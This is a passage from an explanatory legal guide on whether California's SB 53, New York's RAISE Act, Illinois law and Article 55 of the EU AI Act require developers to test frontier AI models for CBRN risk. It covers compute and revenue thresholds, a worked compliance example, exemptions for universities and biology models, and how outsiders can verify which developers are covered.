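- executive orders and published presidential memoranda, including those that revoke earlier ones;
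- court decisions that block or reinstate any relevant provision.

For state law, the equivalent search covers the codes, newly signed acts, agency rules and chapter amendments. In the European Union it also covers the Commission's delegated and implementing acts, and in South Korea it includes the presidential decree and the minister's notices. Documents like these can set details of a test that a short statute leaves out.

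A search for these requirements works better if it combines words for the danger, such as "pathogen", "toxin", "weapon of mass destruction", "catastrophic risk" and "national security", with words for the duty, such as "test", "evaluate", "assess", "red-team", "audit" and "verify". Searching for "CBRN" alone would miss most of the relevant laws because their wording varies. SB 53 names the four kinds of weapon, Article 55 of the EU AI Act refers only to "systemic risks", and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill uses "weaponization".

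A researcher can check the search terms by running them on texts already known to be relevant. If the terms do not find Article 55 or the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, they are too narrow to show that other texts contain no requirement. The researcher should also read the definitions and penalty sections of any law that seems close to requiring testing, because a duty may depend on a term that a keyword search would miss.

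Trackers are useful for finding laws to read, but they cannot prove that no requirement exists. An edition of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list with links to Congress.gov, was last updated on 3 August, so it could not have included the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer announced more than six weeks later. Editors also decide what counts as an AI law, so a tracker might omit a testing duty in a defence or public health act.

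To check a claim that a particular company has no duty to run a CBRN test, a researcher would also have to read the company's framework under SB 53 and any licences or government contracts. Many of those licences and contracts are not public, and the researcher would have no access to classified directives.

Most searches cannot establish that no such law exists, so the conclusion should state only what the search found. After a search like the one above, a researcher could write, "As of 4 December 2026, we had found no published federal statute, regulation or executive order that requires private developers to test AI models for CBRN risk." The researcher should also list the sources and search terms, so that someone else can repeat the search after the new Congress meets in January.

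## How can a researcher check that a requirement applies to a given model?

A CBRN risk law that is in force may still not apply to a particular model, because the model is too small or was released too early, or because its developer earns too little. The table lists seven questions, in the order that saves the most work, and gives the answers under three laws. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the state's current law.

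| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Foundation model above 10^26 operations: section 22757.11(f) and (i) | The same: section 1420(6) and (9) | General-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations: Article 51 |
| Is the developer covered? | Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model; main duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | Whoever places the model on the market under its own name, at any revenue |
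| Is the territory covered? | No clause on territory | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state: section 1425 | Models on the EU market, wherever the developer is |
| Has the date arrived? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Does an exemption apply? | None for universities or open models | Academic research at New York colleges; the Empire AI research consortium | Models made and used only for scientific research |
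| Has other law displaced the duty? | Federal law or a conflicting federal contract could | Federal law could | National law cannot |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorney general | The attorney general; a state office for missing filings | The European Commission |

Illinois uses the same compute and revenue tests as California. South Korea also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations but adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is, so compute alone does not determine whether a requirement applies there.

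California's SB 53 overrides any city or county law passed since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A San Francisco ordinance requiring virology tests would therefore probably have no effect.

### How to count training compute

The laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate this number. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. (Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates them to July 2026. This is probably a slip for July 2025, but it is worth checking for a newer version.)

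One method starts from the design of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token, and about four more to correct the model. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count would overstate the compute.

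The other method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The definition of training also affects the total. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU guidelines count computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards, but not computing used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a separate model to score answers.

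The guidelines accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. The state laws don't mention a margin of error, so a developer whose estimate falls just below 10^26 takes a risk if it treats its model as exempt.

### A worked case

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 3 × 10^11 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. This adds 2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The model exceeds the California and New York threshold only because later training counts toward the total.

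The company might object that much of its reinforcement learning compute went into generating the attempts, and that only the computing that changed the model's parameters should count. It would have to exclude at least half of the 2 × 10^25 operations to bring its total down to 10^26. The objection would probably fail because the statutes count "computing for" reinforcement learning, and generating attempts is an essential part of that process.

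If the company planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer when training began, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" and intends to use that much compute.

If the company has $300 million in revenue, California requires only the basic transparency report, and none of that report's seven required items is a CBRN assessment. If it has $600 million, it must also have a framework and publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

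The figure covers all gross revenue, not just revenue from AI, and includes every company under common control. A start-up with no sales is therefore a large developer if a company with enough revenue controls it. The revenue of an investor without control does not count.

**Release date.** *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Hochul signed the current New York law on 27 March 2026. The law applies from 1 January 2027, so the company owes New York a transparency report if it releases the model on 15 January 2027, but not if it releases it on 15 December 2026.

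Requirements can still apply to a model released before they took effect. New York requires a large developer to have a framework covering all its frontier models, including those already on the market. With $600 million in revenue, the company would need a framework from 1 January even if it had released the model in December. It would also have to produce a transparency report when it released a substantially modified version.

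The release date matters in California too, because the revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. For a December 2026 release the relevant year is 2025, and for a January 2027 release it is 2026. If a company's revenue rose from $300 million in 2025 to $600 million in 2026, delaying the release by one month would make it a large developer, with no grace period under SB 53.

The next table assumes that revenue is the same in both years and that people in all four places can use the model. It leaves out filings unrelated to CBRN risk.

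| Law and revenue | Release on 15 December 2026 | Release on 15 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California, $300 million | Basic report | Basic report |
| California, $600 million | Framework, and report with assessment summaries | The same |
| New York, $300 million | Nothing at release | Basic report |
| New York, $600 million | Nothing at release; framework from 1 January | Framework, and report with assessment summaries |
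| Illinois, $300 million | Nothing at release | Basic report |
| Illinois, $600 million | Nothing at release; framework from 2028 | Report with summaries of assessments under any existing framework; framework from 2028 |
| EU, either revenue | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | The same |

The Illinois rows follow the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also reads most of the act as taking effect in 2027.

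At 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the model is at eleven times the threshold for the EU presumption, so a 30% error would not change whether the presumption applies. Reinforcement learning does not change this either. The company should have notified the Commission well before release because, under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the main training run.

The company could argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, this standard rises as models improve, which helps a company whose model is well behind the leaders. But the company must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The company cannot rely on its safeguards to show that the model poses no systemic risk. It must also comply with Article 55 while the Commission considers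 its arguments.

### Internal use, open weights and fine-tuning

If the company uses the model only internally, it has not "deployed" the model under SB 53 and does not have to produce a transparency report. If its revenue is $600 million, it must still cover internal use in its framework and send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of that use. If its revenue is $300 million, it has neither duty. New York's rules will be similar, and the state's current guidance requires the summaries within 30 days after each quarter, according to the National Law Review.

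In the EU, internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The guidelines give the example of a model used in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Germany could count even if nobody outside the company can use it. An experimental model that only the company's researchers use probably would not.

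Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment in all three states, because it makes the model available for others to use, copy and modify. None of their laws exempts open models, and the EU's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. But a person who downloads the model and runs it at home has no duties under these laws, because they have not trained a frontier model.

A company can try to stay outside the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU market. If a German business then builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the guidelines treat that business as the provider, so it would have to evaluate a model it did not train. SB 53 has no clause on where it applies, but California courts generally presume that a state law does not reach conduct entirely outside the state. That presumption would do little to help a company in Paris that offers its model to Californians.

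Suppose a second company downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 operations. California's SB 53 is better read as not covering that company. Although the law's definition of a frontier model adds fine-tuning to the original run, its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", and the second company has used only a twentieth of the threshold.

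The EU guidelines treat a fine-tuner as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. The second company uses far less than that. But if it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the company exceeds. The same fine-tuning can therefore fall inside or outside the rules depending on what the original developer has disclosed.

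The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares thousands of small businesses from a provider's obligations, but compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes CBRN risk. Removing a model's safeguards, or training it on a small set of papers about pathogens, can take far less than a third of the original compute.

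### Universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. An accredited New York university that trained a model for research would be exempt, but it could lose the exemption if it sold access to businesses. A university in Massachusetts gets no exemption, even if researchers in New York use its model.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the Illinois bill exempts universities. A large university with a teaching hospital can easily have more than $500 million in revenue, so under SB 53's wording it would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. Public universities may fall outside the rules in New York and Illinois, where the definition of a "person" refers to nongovernmental organisations. This may not matter in practice for some time, because few universities can afford such a training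 run.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If a university later offered such a model to the public as a commercial service, the exemption would no longer apply.

### Specialised biology models

A hypothetical model learns from DNA sequences instead of text and designs new ones. If it has 4 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fortieth of the California and New York threshold and a quarter of the EU's.

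A lower threshold alone would not bring this model under the state laws, which cover only foundation models. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA probably fails all three conditions.

In Europe, the model exceeds the 10^23 training operations that the guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but to qualify it must also produce language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines' examples of models outside the rules include one trained with 10^24 operations solely to model weather or physical systems, and a DNA model looks similar. The Commission can designate smaller models as having systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose.

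The revoked 2023 US executive order would have covered the DNA model because it set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the current laws in the table has an equivalent threshold.

The gap is easiest to defend for tools that only a specialist can use. A DNA sequence is of little help to a novice, who would still need to make the DNA and grow the organism. Many of these tools come from university groups that could not afford compliance staff, and researchers use them to design medicines and vaccines. But a specialist is also the most capable of turning a dangerous design into a real organism, and a law aimed at mass-casualty weapons should address that case. If an AI agent operates the tool, the laws may cover the agent's developer, but the tool's developer has no duty to assess the tool.

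Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, creates a similar gap for general models. The EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the large model, so the small one may acquire much of the large model's knowledge of biology while staying below the threshold.

The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But its instructions are to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier", so the review may not cover specialised biology tools.

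### What outsiders cannot know

A Commission spokesperson said it should be fairly easy for companies to assess whether their models count as general-purpose, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Anyone else will find it much harder to apply a compute threshold, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, and in Europe developers report it to the Commission, not to the public.

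If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, an outsider can use the first formula. Otherwise they have to estimate training compute from reports about hardware. For example, a journalist might report that a company trained a model on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If the company achieved half of that, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If it achieved a third, the total is about 8.6 × 10^25, which is below the California threshold. The journalist might also leave out later reinforcement learning, or include time the company spent on other projects.

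When even the hardware is unknown, researchers may estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. This is the weakest method, because a developer with better data or training techniques can get the same scores from much less compute. The estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of several. An estimate of 8 × 10^25 that could be off by a factor of three is enough to establish that the model exceeds the EU threshold, but not whether it exceeds California's.

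Revenue is also hard to check, since private companies rarely publish audited accounts and outsiders may not know which companies are under common control. New York and Illinois will make checking easier, because both must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. New York's financial regulator has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. A company on the list has in effect said that it is a large developer, but a company may be missing either because it is exempt or because it has not filed.

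The most useful evidence is often a developer's statement, in its framework or transparency report, that it published the document to comply with one of these laws. In the EU, Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so researchers don't need to estimate compute for any model on that list.

A researcher may know that a duty applies but not whether the developer has met it. Summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from public records laws in all three states, and developers can redact CBRN results from the documents they publish, so a researcher can check whether a company published a summary but often not whether it left out an important test. California's Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, so its recommendations may reduce the uncertainty about compute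 and revenue.

### Stating the result

A statement that a requirement applies should include every condition on which the answer depends. It should name the provision and use the law's own verb. If the compute or revenue figure is uncertain, the sentence should begin with "if". For the worked case, a researcher could write:

As of 4 December 2026, section 22757.12(c)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code applies to a company releasing on 15 December 2026 a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in 2025. By the time it releases the model, the company must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments made under its own framework and of their results. The section does not require it to run any particular CBRN test.
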